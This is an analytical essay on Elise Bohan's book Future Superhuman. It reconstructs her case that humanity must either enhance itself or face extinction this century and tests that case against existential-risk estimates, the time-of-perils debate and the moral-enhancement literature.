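# Elise Bohan's argument in Future Superhuman: transcend or go extinct this century

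## The book and its main claim

Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to overcome the biological limits of being human. Its advocates have mostly presented it as an opportunity for longer lives and sharper minds. In *Future Superhuman* (2022), the Australian historian Elise Bohan makes a more urgent case, arguing that people need enhancement to survive in the long run. She argues that humanity has reached an evolutionary fork between a superhuman future and extinction, and that what happens this century will determine which path it takes.

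UNSW Press, the book's publisher, puts the choice most bluntly, advertising a superhuman future "or, if we blunder, extinction". Bohan was a little more careful in an interview with the bookseller Booktopia, *Read a Q&A with Elise Bohan, author of Future Superhuman* (2022). She called superhumanity the "likely (and most sustainable) direction to aim for", at least for those who hope to preserve sentience, intelligence, exploration, curiosity and innovation. She also said that the fate of "earth-originating-intelligent-life" is at stake, a phrase broader than "humanity" because it would include machines that humans build. Celina Ribeiro's profile of Bohan in *The Guardian*, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Epitaph for Transhumanism* (2022), mentions a cure for ageing, the end of work, babies born outside the womb, virtual children and non-human partners as possible features of a superhuman future.

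### Bohan's background

Bohan came to the subject as a historian. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *A history of transhumanism* (2018), at Macquarie University in Sydney, and describes it as the first book-length history of transhumanism. It covers what she calls proto-transhumanist thinking from the Scientific Revolution to the late twentieth century, and then the modern movements. The last part is titled "Why transhumanism matters", and she ends the thesis by claiming that transhumanist ideas and technologies are already fundamental features of the modern world. She had therefore made one of the main arguments of *Future Superhuman* four years before the book came out.

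Bohan's supervisor was David Christian, the historian who named big history. Big history treats the whole past, from the origin of the cosmos to the present, as a single story. A historian with that training has an obvious reason to ask what comes after humans, because in big history every earlier stage gave way to another. According to her contributor's note in *Griffith Review*, an Australian literary quarterly, Bohan also taught at Macquarie and wrote the introduction to DK's *Big History* (2016).

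When *Future Superhuman* appeared, Bohan was a senior research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005. Anders Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member, names her book among the institute's works of popular science in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. He also recalls that James Martin, who provided the first funding, saw the present century as a "make or break century". Bohan uses the same phrase in her subtitle, *Our transhuman lives in a make-or-break century*.

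Human enhancement and global catastrophic risk were among the institute's main interests in its first years. Sandberg reports that its work on cognitive enhancement was coming to an end by 2010, because enhancement seemed likely to have little impact over the following years compared with catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. Bohan reconnects the two subjects by proposing enhancement as part of the answer to the risks.

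The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, though he concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics. By the institute's account, the dispute was administrative, and it has no bearing on whether Bohan is right.

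Bohan appears to have published little since the book. When Booktopia asked in June 2022 what she would do next, she answered "Something very different". In a scholarly chapter of unclear date, she judges the dispute over whether Nietzsche anticipated the transhumanists to be mostly "much ado about nothing". Her latest dated piece that is easy to find is *The transhuman era* (Bohan, 2023), a May 2023 essay, again in Griffith Review. It begins on a summer's day in 2022, when she was thinking about artificial intelligence and wondered whether she had less than ten years to live. She had long expected a world full of AI, but had thought it was a couple of decades away. *Future Superhuman* was released at about the same time, so she seems to have shortened her timetable almost as soon as the book was out.

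### The tradition and the terms

The tradition that Bohan claims is older than the word "transhumanism", which the British biologist Julian Huxley popularised in 1957. In *Daedalus* (1923), another British biologist, J. B. S. Haldane, imagined children growing outside the womb and remarked that people tend to see each biological invention as a perversion before they get used to it. In a radio interview, RNZ's *Elise Bohan* (2022), Bohan dated the organised movement to roughly 1990, when the philosopher Max More and technologists such as Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky began to talk "in a really cogent way" about using technology to become other than human. She said that transhumanists accept the humanists' tools of education, learning and the arts but would add gene editing and artificial intelligence. Some transhumanists claim a much longer ancestry. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist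 Thought*, holds that the desire to acquire new capacities is as old as the species.

Bohan introduces her three main terms together on the third page of the book, in a passage that Neil Mudford quotes in his critical review, *AI, AI, Oh??*. The "transhuman era" is her name for the present, in which technology is changing humans into something categorically new. A "posthuman" is a being or state so changed that it no longer counts as human. A "superhuman" future is the posthuman future "in its best incarnation", so the term is partly a value judgement. Some posthuman futures could be bad, and humans might also stay much as they are for a very long time. Bohan's definitions don't rule out either possibility, so she needs further reasons to reduce the options to transcendence and extinction.

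"Enhancement" means using technology to raise human abilities above their natural range, as opposed to treating illness. Bohan does not draw this line sharply. The examples she gave RNZ ranged from treating cancer and single-gene disorders such as cystic fibrosis to slowing ageing. Curing cystic fibrosis is ordinary medicine. Extending life well beyond 120 years, which she also discussed, would be enhancement unless one regards old age as a disease, as Mudford reports Bohan does in the book.

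An "existential risk" is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Sandberg's definition is broader and includes any loss of humanity's "long-term potential". By that standard, a humanity that lived contentedly for a million years without enhancement might count as a catastrophe, and half of Bohan's thesis would be true by definition. The thesis is much more substantial if the alternative to transcending is extinction or permanent collapse.

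In a public debate with Bohan in January 2023, the columnist Mary Harrington (2023), a critic of transhumanism, defined transhumanists as people who give human nature no special standing in culture or politics and think it "morally necessary" to improve on that nature through technology. Bohan also used the word "necessary" in an interview with Booktopia, but in a practical sense. She said the world has too many complex problems and "not enough bandwidth to solve them". Someone could accept this practical claim while rejecting the moral duty Harrington describes.

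### The introduction's three arguments

Bohan makes three different kinds of argument in her introduction. The first, which is descriptive, is that we already live in a transhuman era. She told Booktopia that the old scripts for work, relationships, child-rearing and the search for meaning are breaking down because a "major evolutionary transition" is under way. Much of her evidence is familiar. She reminded RNZ's listeners that in vitro fertilisation, antibiotics and Caesarean sections would have seemed extreme to some of our ancestors, and that people twenty years ago would have found it abhorrent to walk around tethered to a phone. Stem cell research was a major bioethical controversy in the early 2000s and now troubles hardly anyone. She expects life extension to follow the same course, with aversion and perhaps protest at first, then rapid acceptance.

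Bohan's description includes a forecast that everything that makes us human "is poised to be transformed or superseded". Telephones and Caesareans support that forecast only if the trend continues, which Bohan thinks it will. She told RNZ that individual technologies go through hype and disappointment, citing self-driving cars, which have taken longer than promised, but she sees the overall progress of information technology as steady or accelerating.

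Her second argument is that we need to stay on this path. A description of the present cannot establish this prescription alone, since a person may agree that technology is transforming humanity and want it to stop. Bohan therefore also claims that humans as they are will not last. The phrase she used to Booktopia, a "likely (and most sustainable) direction to aim for", combines a forecast with advice. It helps to keep the two apart, because there would be little point in urging people towards a superhuman future that was coming whatever they did.

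Bohan's third argument is a warning that the transition will be rough. The changes she listed for Booktopia include the decline of the nine-to-five job, a continued fall in fertility and the rise of AI friends and lovers, and she granted that much of this sounds "confronting". Mudford reports that in the book she writes that people will "need a gram of soma" on the way, a reference to the drug that keeps everyone docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Her equivalent is virtual entertainment and machine companionship. Mudford finds the destination disturbing enough that people would always need the relief. Bohan treats the hardship as part of getting through the transition, which she still recommends.

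Bohan (2019) put the matter differently three years before the book, in *On becoming posthuman*, another Griffith Review essay. It opens with the observation that our 185-millionth great-grandparents were fish and that our descendants "will not be human forever". Biological evolution, she writes, is no longer the major driver of change in the biosphere, and humans are now in control. She quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to become as complex as us within a century and then to surpass everything we know. He saw these "mind children" as our post-biological offspring and expected their human parents to fade.

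Bohan's 2019 essay also has two outcomes, but they differ from the book's. "Barring any major setbacks", she writes, we will either become superhuman or develop posthuman life that supersedes us. Intelligence continues in both cases, and disaster appears only in the opening condition. In *Future Superhuman*, disaster is one of the two outcomes, and the claim has changed from a prediction about where evolution is going to an instruction about what people must do to avoid the worst. This leaves unclear where being superseded fits in the book, since it is no longer a separate outcome.

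### The argument in five premises

Bohan writes for general readers and does not set out her case in numbered steps. The argument below is a reconstruction based on the book and on interviews she gave when it came out.

1. Dangerous technologies are accumulating.
2. Humans, as evolution has left them, cannot manage these technologies for long.
3. Restraint and better institutions will not suffice to close the gap.
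4. More-than-human intelligence can suffice, and it can arrive in time.
5. What follows us would keep what matters about us.

Bohan concludes, as she prescribes in her introduction, that humanity needs to stay on the path towards a superhuman future. Her description of the transhuman era is not one of the five premises. A reader could accept everything she observes about telephones and fertility clinics and still reject all five premises, or find her description overblown and accept them. Her warning of a rough transition is not a premise either, although a transition rough enough to be fatal would count against the fourth premise.

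If the first three premises are true, unenhanced humanity is heading for catastrophe, but that alone is not a reason to support transhumanism. The fourth premise offers a way out. It makes one claim about what greater intelligence could do and another about timing, and either could be false even if the other is true. "More-than-human intelligence" has to be a broad term because, by Mudford's account, Bohan allows for both humans with AI enhancements and AI-directed beings that replace humans. The fifth premise is needed because such a successor might manage every danger and still care about nothing that humans have valued.

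Bohan states some of these premises more openly than others. She gave RNZ the first two together, saying that civilisations have had nuclear weapons for only about seventy years, that cheap engineered pathogens and advanced AI are now joining them, and that the people in charge are "very limited ape-brained creatures" who evolved for the Palaeolithic. The book's sixth chapter is titled "Unfit custodians of the future". Readers have to piece together the third premise. She offers the failure to act early on climate change as her best example of human incapacity, and she told RNZ that she would rather see Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos in charge of some new technologies than any world leader, since they at least understand what they are releasing.

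Bohan states the fourth directly in the book, writing that a safe future will need help from minds "less tribal, myopic and self-interested than our own" and that inventing them is the most crucial task of the century. The fifth rests on a list she gave Booktopia of what people love most about humanity, which includes sentience and curiosity but not the human body or the human species. Later in the book, she predicts a "post-biological" future in which minds and bodies are digital.

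## Why Bohan thinks unenhanced humans are in danger this century

Bohan compares humanity to a crew juggling grenades on a ship that is heading for an iceberg. The iceberg is climate change, a slow, visible danger that the crew has done too little to avoid. The grenades are nuclear weapons, pandemics and artificial intelligence, any of which could go off suddenly. Avoiding climate disaster would not protect humanity from these other dangers, and having to manage them makes it harder to deal with climate change.

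The image combines her first two premises. Dangerous technologies accumulate because people can rarely uninvent them, so each new one adds another way to fail, while the human crew stays the same. In her interview with RNZ, Bohan played down asteroids and said the real danger lies in the flaws of human design. She said that brains that evolved for Palaeolithic life are poorly suited to global diplomacy, or to overseeing machines whose decisions do not match human thinking and which we cannot fully reverse-engineer. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already called humans unfit for the future on similar grounds.

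Apart from slowness on climate change, her main evidence in that interview was the Cold War, which she thinks we survived by luck. We can't tell from seventy years of survival whether the risk was low or high. If nuclear weapons brought, for example, a 0.7% chance of disaster every year, civilisation would still have about a 61% chance of getting through seventy years. Near misses are better evidence of luck, but the most famous one complicates her view of brains, because in 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was false.

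### The deadline

Bohan writes that extinction would probably come this century "or not long after". She also makes the far weaker claim that we cannot hold such technologies safely for "many more millennia".

If the annual risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity is a constant *r*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. To use invented numbers, an annual risk of 0.1% would give humanity a 90% chance of surviving the next 100 years, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000, and a less than 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Her remark about millennia would then be entirely correct, but humanity would still very probably survive this century. For extinction within a century to be as likely as survival, the annual risk would have to be about 0.7%, seven times as high.

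This century is therefore make-or-break only if the risk of extinction is already high or rises quickly. Rising risk fits Bohan's first premise better, since she thinks dangerous technologies are multiplying. If the annual risk began at 0.1% and doubled every 25 years (also an invented rate), the chance of extinction within a century would be a little over 40%. But she would then have to show that the risk is growing roughly that fast, which she can't do just by listing dangerous technologies.

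### Estimates of the risk

The best-known estimate of these dangers comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bohan. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He also explains the danger much as she does, writing that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover (quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*). Because the two were colleagues in a small field, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

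Ord's total combines risks of very different sizes. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, he repeated his original estimates of 1 in 1,000 for climate change, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. These estimates are a problem for Bohan's evidence, because her two examples of human failure, the Cold War and climate change, concern the two dangers that Ord considers a hundred times less likely than AI to end humanity's prospects. On his figures, most of the danger comes from AI, which is also the technology that Bohan hopes will help to rescue us.

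In the talk, Ord declined to give new numbers, saying that none had moved far, but he did describe whether each risk had risen or fallen. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were no longer on the worst path scientists had modelled and extreme sensitivity to carbon dioxide now looked less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and a donor that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. For pandemics and AI, he found changes in both directions and no clear trend. His original figures were rough, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his request that readers take from them only the right order of magnitude.

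More recent assessments rely partly on older forecasts. In October 2026 a Lancet commission on threats to health announced a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission's figures for extinction through AI by 2100 came from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. AI specialists had put the chance at 3%, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had put it at 0.4%.

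Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports 6% for the experts, with an interval from 3.4% to 10%, and 1% for the superforecasters, with an interval from 0.55% to 1.23%. The intervals do not overlap, so the two groups seem to have had a real disagreement. They had four months to debate and incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views.

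In their short-term predictions, both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly than the experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. This may not make the experts' gloomier view of extinction more trustworthy, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about long-term risk. Still, anyone who expected little danger from AI this century because they expected slow progress should now reconsider.

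Some people closer to the technology are far more worried. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said there was a more than one in ten chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a percentage sounds scientific but is not based on data. The objection also applies to the estimates from Ord and the tournament, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. All these numbers are judgements, and they are useful mainly for showing what a claim like Bohan's commits her to.

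The table converts four of the estimates into a constant annual risk. None of the forecasters claimed the risk would stay constant; the last two columns assume this only to put their estimates on a common scale.

| Estimate | What it covers | Equivalent annual risk | Time until extinction or existential catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord in *The Precipice*: 1 in 6 within 100 years | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 0.18% | About 380 years |
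| Tournament experts: 6% by 2100 | Extinction from any cause | 0.08% | About 870 years |
| Tournament superforecasters: 1% by 2100 | Extinction from any cause | 0.013% | About 5,400 years |
| Hubinger: over 10% within a decade | Extinction caused by AI | Over 1% | Under 66 years |

Only Hubinger's estimate would make extinction this century more likely than not, and only if the danger continued at the same level after the first decade. At Ord's rate, extinction would not become more likely than not until about 2400, which stretches "not long after". The tournament figures fit Bohan's remark about millennia much better than they fit her subtitle. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because her forecast assumes that humans stay as they are, while the forecasters could expect change. Her alarm could also be justified by a chance below 50%, since few people would accept even a one-in-six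 risk of everyone dying.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. These answers are not forecasts of extinction this century, because the question set no deadline and also covered outcomes in which people lose control of their future but stay alive.

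### Extinction and collapse

Killing everyone is much harder than wrecking a civilisation. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the many environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to miss the threat or fail to respond in time. The tournament participants allowed for this difference. The experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

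The difference matters most for Bohan in the case of climate change. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the Lancet commission assessed 17 threats and gave only two of them "extinction potential": malicious uses of AI, including the design of bioweapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The commission placed climate change among the other 15, along with obesity and smoking. Warming of 10 to 20°C might conceivably end humanity, but reaching it might require burning all the fossil fuel on Earth. Ord doubts that even this would be an existential catastrophe.

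The status of nuclear war is less settled. Ord said in 2024 that there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow. The commission was less reassuring. But a war could kill billions without meeting either standard, and a collapse from which civilisation recovered would not be an existential catastrophe.

Bohan can reply that climate change makes the other dangers worse. Famine, migration and disputes over water could make war more likely, and governments under strain may handle pathogens and AI carelessly. This is plausible, but her argument about extinction would still depend on those other dangers, with climate change only contributing to them.

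### The time of perils

Bohan's outlook resembles the time of perils hypothesis, which philosophers named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. The hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through the dangerous period. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises it at length in *High risk, low reward*. He asks whether someone who believes present risk is high can also believe that reducing it has astronomical value, but he does not try to show that present risk is low.

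He starts with a simple model in which each century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of human life, and halving the risk in this century alone adds just half a century's worth. The gain is small because the same risk returns every century. Surviving this century is enormously valuable only if the risk falls soon afterwards and stays low.

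Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she has every reason to do all she can to stay alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does. Thorstad applies the same reasoning to humanity, with a risk of extinction of 20% per century. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Bohan's subtitle suggests something like the short period, but her remark about "many more millennia" allows for a long one, in which no single century would decide humanity's future.

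People usually think the risk is high because technology has become more destructive and will presumably become more so. Sagan and Ord hope the risk will fall as humanity grows wiser. Thorstad finds this short on detail, and the effects he can quantify are too small. For example, if all nations united into a single actor, a country with 5% of the world's population would be considering the safety of a group twenty times as large. For India or China, which each have over 15%, the group would be less than seven times as large. He thinks the risk would need to fall by far more than that.

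Thorstad also examines Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies should spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less to gain from extra consumption. He answers that the risks people fear most grow with technology, whereas Aschenbrenner's model ties them to consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it.

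Much of this supports Bohan, who also doubts that people will become wise enough by ordinary means. Matthew Rendall, replying to Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), likewise suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer". In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the perilous period by managing existential risks for everyone. Bohan's solution is close to that one, so he has not refuted her. But he has shown that for her solution to work, the successors would have to reduce the risk and keep it low while their own technology grew more powerful.

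### Brains or institutions?

The main objection to her second premise is that people with Palaeolithic brains have already solved some global problems. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign against the disease in 1967, with help from both sides in the Cold War, and declared it eradicated in 1980. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Every country has since ratified it, and nearly all of the chemicals it first targeted have been phased out. Human brains did not change between these successes and the failure to act early on climate change, so they cannot explain the different outcomes. Institutions are the obvious candidate. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted trade with countries that stayed out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

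Bohan could answer that these were easy cases. Smallpox had a good vaccine, visible symptoms and no animal host. A small number of companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could develop substitutes. The whole economy depends on fossil fuels, however, and perhaps our brains can build institutions only for the simpler problems. But even climate change, her best example, now supports her case less strongly. The emissions outlook has improved, and Ord credits human action with part of the improvement. It is fair to say that humans have responded too slowly, but they are far from incapable of responding.

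The response to Covid gave both sides some evidence, because unenhanced humans did one part of it very well and another badly. Scientists produced several vaccines within a year, although experts had expected this to take at least a couple of years. But international unity lasted a few months before the response split along familiar political lines, and Ord was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States then spent on preparing for the next pandemic.

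AI is a harder test of Bohan's argument, because the problem there does not seem to be a lack of understanding. Bohan preferred Elon Musk to elected leaders because he knows what he is releasing. Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" by AI at 20%, as Anderson notes, but he still builds it. Ord describes a race between companies that could push them into riskier releases and make it harder to stop. In such a race, each company can see the danger and still have a reason to continue. Better rules might change that reason. The Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) describes a report that calls on such grounds for stronger global cooperation and governance, covering threats from climate change to the use of AI in military decisions.

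The best reply on Bohan's behalf is that past successes are not enough, because humanity has to avoid a fatal failure every time. Suppose that people had a 95% chance (another invented figure) of safely managing each new dangerous technology. They would have a 60% chance of managing ten in a row and a 36% chance of managing twenty. Even the victory over smallpox was less complete than it looks, because the Soviet Union, which donated a large share of the vaccine, also ran a secret programme to turn the virus into a weapon.

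The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that people learn nothing from one technology to the next, when most failures are survivable and some teach useful lessons. It also doesn't depend on humans having Palaeolithic brains, since any custodian with a 5% failure rate would face the same odds. The reply therefore counts against unenhanced humans in particular only if a more intelligent custodian would fail much less often.

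## Why she treats enhancement as necessary, and whether it would work in time

Bohan thinks a more intelligent custodian would do better. To remedy the lack of "bandwidth" she described to Booktopia, she proposed using technology to "infuse the global system with more intelligence". In the book, she develops this into an argument for more-than-human powers.

If her account of the danger is right, the world needs more problem-solving, but people can do more of it without changing themselves. They can educate more children, pay more researchers to work on neglected risks or build better instruments. Bohan's own examples are mostly of tools that, like a microscope, help people without making them superhuman. She told RNZ that AI would help people analyse data, speed up the discovery of drugs and materials, and find new methods of farming, manufacturing and geoengineering.

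### Three ways to add intelligence

People could improve themselves biologically, with drugs, gene editing or embryo selection. They could merge with machines, most obviously through brain implants. Or they could stay as they are and build AI that does the work. Bohan has spoken warmly of all three. She counts gene editing among the transhumanists' tools. Asked by Booktopia for a book she had loved, she chose *Peter 2.0*, a memoir by a man with motor neurone disease who, as she put it, turned himself into a cyborg. She expects AI to be like electricity, everywhere and almost invisible.

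If AI could manage the world's dangers for us, unenhanced humans might survive for a very long time under its protection and would not have to choose between transcending and dying out. To show that humans must change, Bohan would have to show that AI alone would be inadequate or unsafe. Otherwise she would have to count a civilisation as superhuman because AI runs it, even if its people are much like us. Her hope for less tribal minds suggests she would do so, since such minds need not have started out human.

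Enhancing people also carries different risks from handing the work to AI. A drug or an implant that makes people cleverer leaves the same people, with the same loyalties and grudges, in control of nuclear weapons. If AI does the work instead, it takes over some of that control, and nobody can yet reliably check how the AI will use it.

### Slowing down, regulating and reforming

Bohan's argument also depends on her third premise, that restraint and better institutions will not be enough. Instead of enhancing themselves, people could slow the most dangerous technologies, regulate the others and reform the institutions that oversee them. In the RNZ interview, she mostly criticised the people who would regulate, because she thinks they lack the "robust understanding" of new technology that Musk and Bezos have.

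This is a reason to want regulators who understand technology, and governments can hire them. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, observe that pilots, doctors and chefs often have power over hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing it. Pilots understand aeroplanes far better than any prime minister does, but few people would let them write all the rules of aviation.

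If deciding requires understanding, Musk may not be qualified either, since Bohan thinks we cannot fully understand how advanced AI makes its decisions. Her reasoning seems to lead towards a non-human decision-maker, and she told RNZ that she expects intelligent systems "at the helm of finance" and in the administration of companies. She thinks they would generate enough wealth to make a universal basic income affordable. She also warned that AI could be the best or the worst thing that ever happened to us. Even her optimistic version needs competent politicians to tax the wealth and share it out.

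Slowing dangerous technology could achieve more than Bohan allows. In the earlier example, the annual risk of extinction starts at 0.1% and doubles every 25 years, which gives a little over a 40% chance of extinction within a century. If restraint stretched the doubling time to 50 years, that chance would fall to about 19%, with no change in human nature. Bohan could reply that restraint only postpones the problem, since the annual risk would still reach 1.6%, after two centuries instead of one. That is a good reply to anyone who would rely on delay for millennia, but a weaker one to someone who wants to use the extra century to build better institutions or find out which enhancements are safe.

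She also remarked that "you can't overhaul institutions overnight", or human habits. She was explaining why new technologies tend to disappoint at first, but the remark also supports her third premise, since it suggests that reform may come too late. It counts against her fourth as well, because advocates of enhancement would have to persuade the same legislatures and hospitals and change the same habits.

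### Intelligence without moral improvement

Persson and Savulescu, two philosophers who share much of Bohan's diagnosis, raised a well-known objection to making people cleverer. They argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement could make humanity less safe unless moral enhancement accompanied it. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they went further, claiming that the future of the species depends on urgently finding ways to improve human moral motivation, such as drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

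Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Science gives ever smaller groups the means to harm millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed up science. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want to use those means. Faster science therefore makes the world more dangerous in at least one respect until effective moral enhancement exists. Persson and Savulescu concentrate on malice but accept that negligence and incompetence are also dangerous.

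They argue that doing harm is easier than doing good. Most drivers, they point out, could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. The campaign against smallpox took ten years to save 300 million lives, on what they call a generous estimate, and it had to reach every country. A group that released a modified virus in every major airport could kill as many people much more quickly. The worst case they consider is "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. No one could do an equal amount of good, because no one can guarantee that worthwhile life will last forever.

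These comparisons mostly set one attacker against one rescuer. In practice, defenders usually outnumber attackers and have far more money, so a general rise in intelligence might help defence more than attack. Whether it would probably depends on the weapon. More intelligence could speed up vaccine development, but it would do little to protect a city once a nuclear bomb had gone off.

Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, gives the best reply to Persson and Savulescu. She accepts that cognitive enhancement is risky, but argues that refusing it is risky too, since people might then fail to solve problems that threaten their survival. She adds that moral enhancement would require major scientific advances, which cleverer scientists could make sooner. She also criticises an analogy in the 2008 paper, which compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything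 and a 2% chance of a small gain. She answers that the gain may be small for people who already live well, but could be very large for those who struggle with disease or crop failure.

Fenton's main example was climate change. She wrote that we would "almost certainly" not find a solution to it without cognitive enhancement. That claim is less convincing now because the outlook for emissions has improved, partly through the efforts of unenhanced people. Her point about the science behind moral enhancement is stronger, and Persson and Savulescu largely accept it. They deny wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold and ask why we can't have both kinds of enhancement.

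In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese propose giving cognitive enhancement first, under careful regulation, to the researchers who are trying to develop moral enhancement. Once there was a safe and effective method of moral enhancement, members of the public would have to accept it before they could receive cognitive enhancement. The plan avoids needless delay, but a government that could restrict a valuable technology to one group of researchers, and later impose conditions on everyone else, would already have much of the restraint that Bohan thinks humans lack.

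Other critics doubt that anyone can separate cognitive from moral enhancement. John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, holds that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports his view that cognitive enhancement is our best defence against disaster. Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that making someone think better partly requires making them morally better. If so, Bohan could expect greater intelligence to bring some moral improvement. It is unclear how much, since intelligent Soviet scientists worked on turning smallpox into a weapon.

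The objection applies less to Bohan than to someone who only wants to make people cleverer. She told Booktopia that technology could "expand our capacity for empathy and connection". But when she explains why enhancement is necessary, she talks about bandwidth. Tribalism and self-interest are moral faults, so her argument depends on people having better motives as well as more intelligence, and in her interviews she said much less about how to improve their motives.

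*Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, argues that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, then deficient people would have to design the enhancement programme, and their policies would probably share their faults. Bohan faces a similar problem, because the humans she considers unfit would have to design the minds that surpass them. She could answer that humans may find it easier to build a good custodian once than to be good custodians forever. Perhaps so, but a great deal would then depend on getting the design right the first time.

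### A one-off risk

A simple calculation shows how the gamble could improve humanity's chance of survival. Suppose that unenhanced humanity faces a constant 0.1% annual risk of extinction, and that the transition to more-than-human intelligence carries a one-off 10% risk of extinction but then cuts the annual risk to 0.01%. With the transition, the chance of surviving *t* years is 0.9 × 0.9999^*t*. The table adds three variations, and all the numbers are invented.

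| Path | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 90% | 37% |
| Better institutions halve the annual risk | 95% | 61% |
| Transition now, with a one-off risk of 10% | 89% | 81% |
| Transition in ten years, with a one-off risk of 5% | 93% | 85% |
| Transition now, but the annual risk stays at 0.1% | 81% | 33% |

This may be the best case for Bohan's position. The immediate transition slightly lowers the chance of surviving this century but more than doubles the chance of surviving the millennium. Its chance of survival takes about 117 years to overtake that of doing nothing, and about 260 years to overtake that of better institutions. She could therefore be right that humanity needs enhancement in the long run even if this century is not decisive. The gain disappears if the successors fail to lower the annual risk, as they might if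 their own technology kept creating new dangers.

The calculation can also favour waiting. If the transition would remove an annual risk of 0.1%, waiting ten years would lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point, so the delay would be worthwhile even if it only reduced the one-off risk from 10% to 9%. Haste is more reasonable if the annual risk is 1%, because the same delay would then make sense only if it brought the one-off risk below about 0.6%.

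Ord estimates that most of the danger comes from AI, which complicates the case for haste. If the transition consists of building more powerful AI, that danger is a reason to build it sooner only if somebody else is going to build it anyway, and less safely. Companies racing to build AI often believe this about their competitors.

### AI as danger and remedy

Bohan's fourth premise requires more-than-human intelligence to arrive in time, and biological enhancement is slow because children take so long to grow up. If parents select an embryo in December 2026, the child will turn 30 in 2057. The likely gains also looked small in 2019, when Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting the embryo with the best genetic score would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic prediction could raise that figure, but children would still take as long to grow up, even if every parent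 could afford the procedure.

Brain implants could work within a single lifetime. In January 2024, Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its first device in a human, a paralysed patient who used it to move a computer cursor by thought. This was treatment rather than enhancement, since it restored a lost ability. Controlling a computer by thought is also a long way from having better judgement about pathogens or nuclear weapons.

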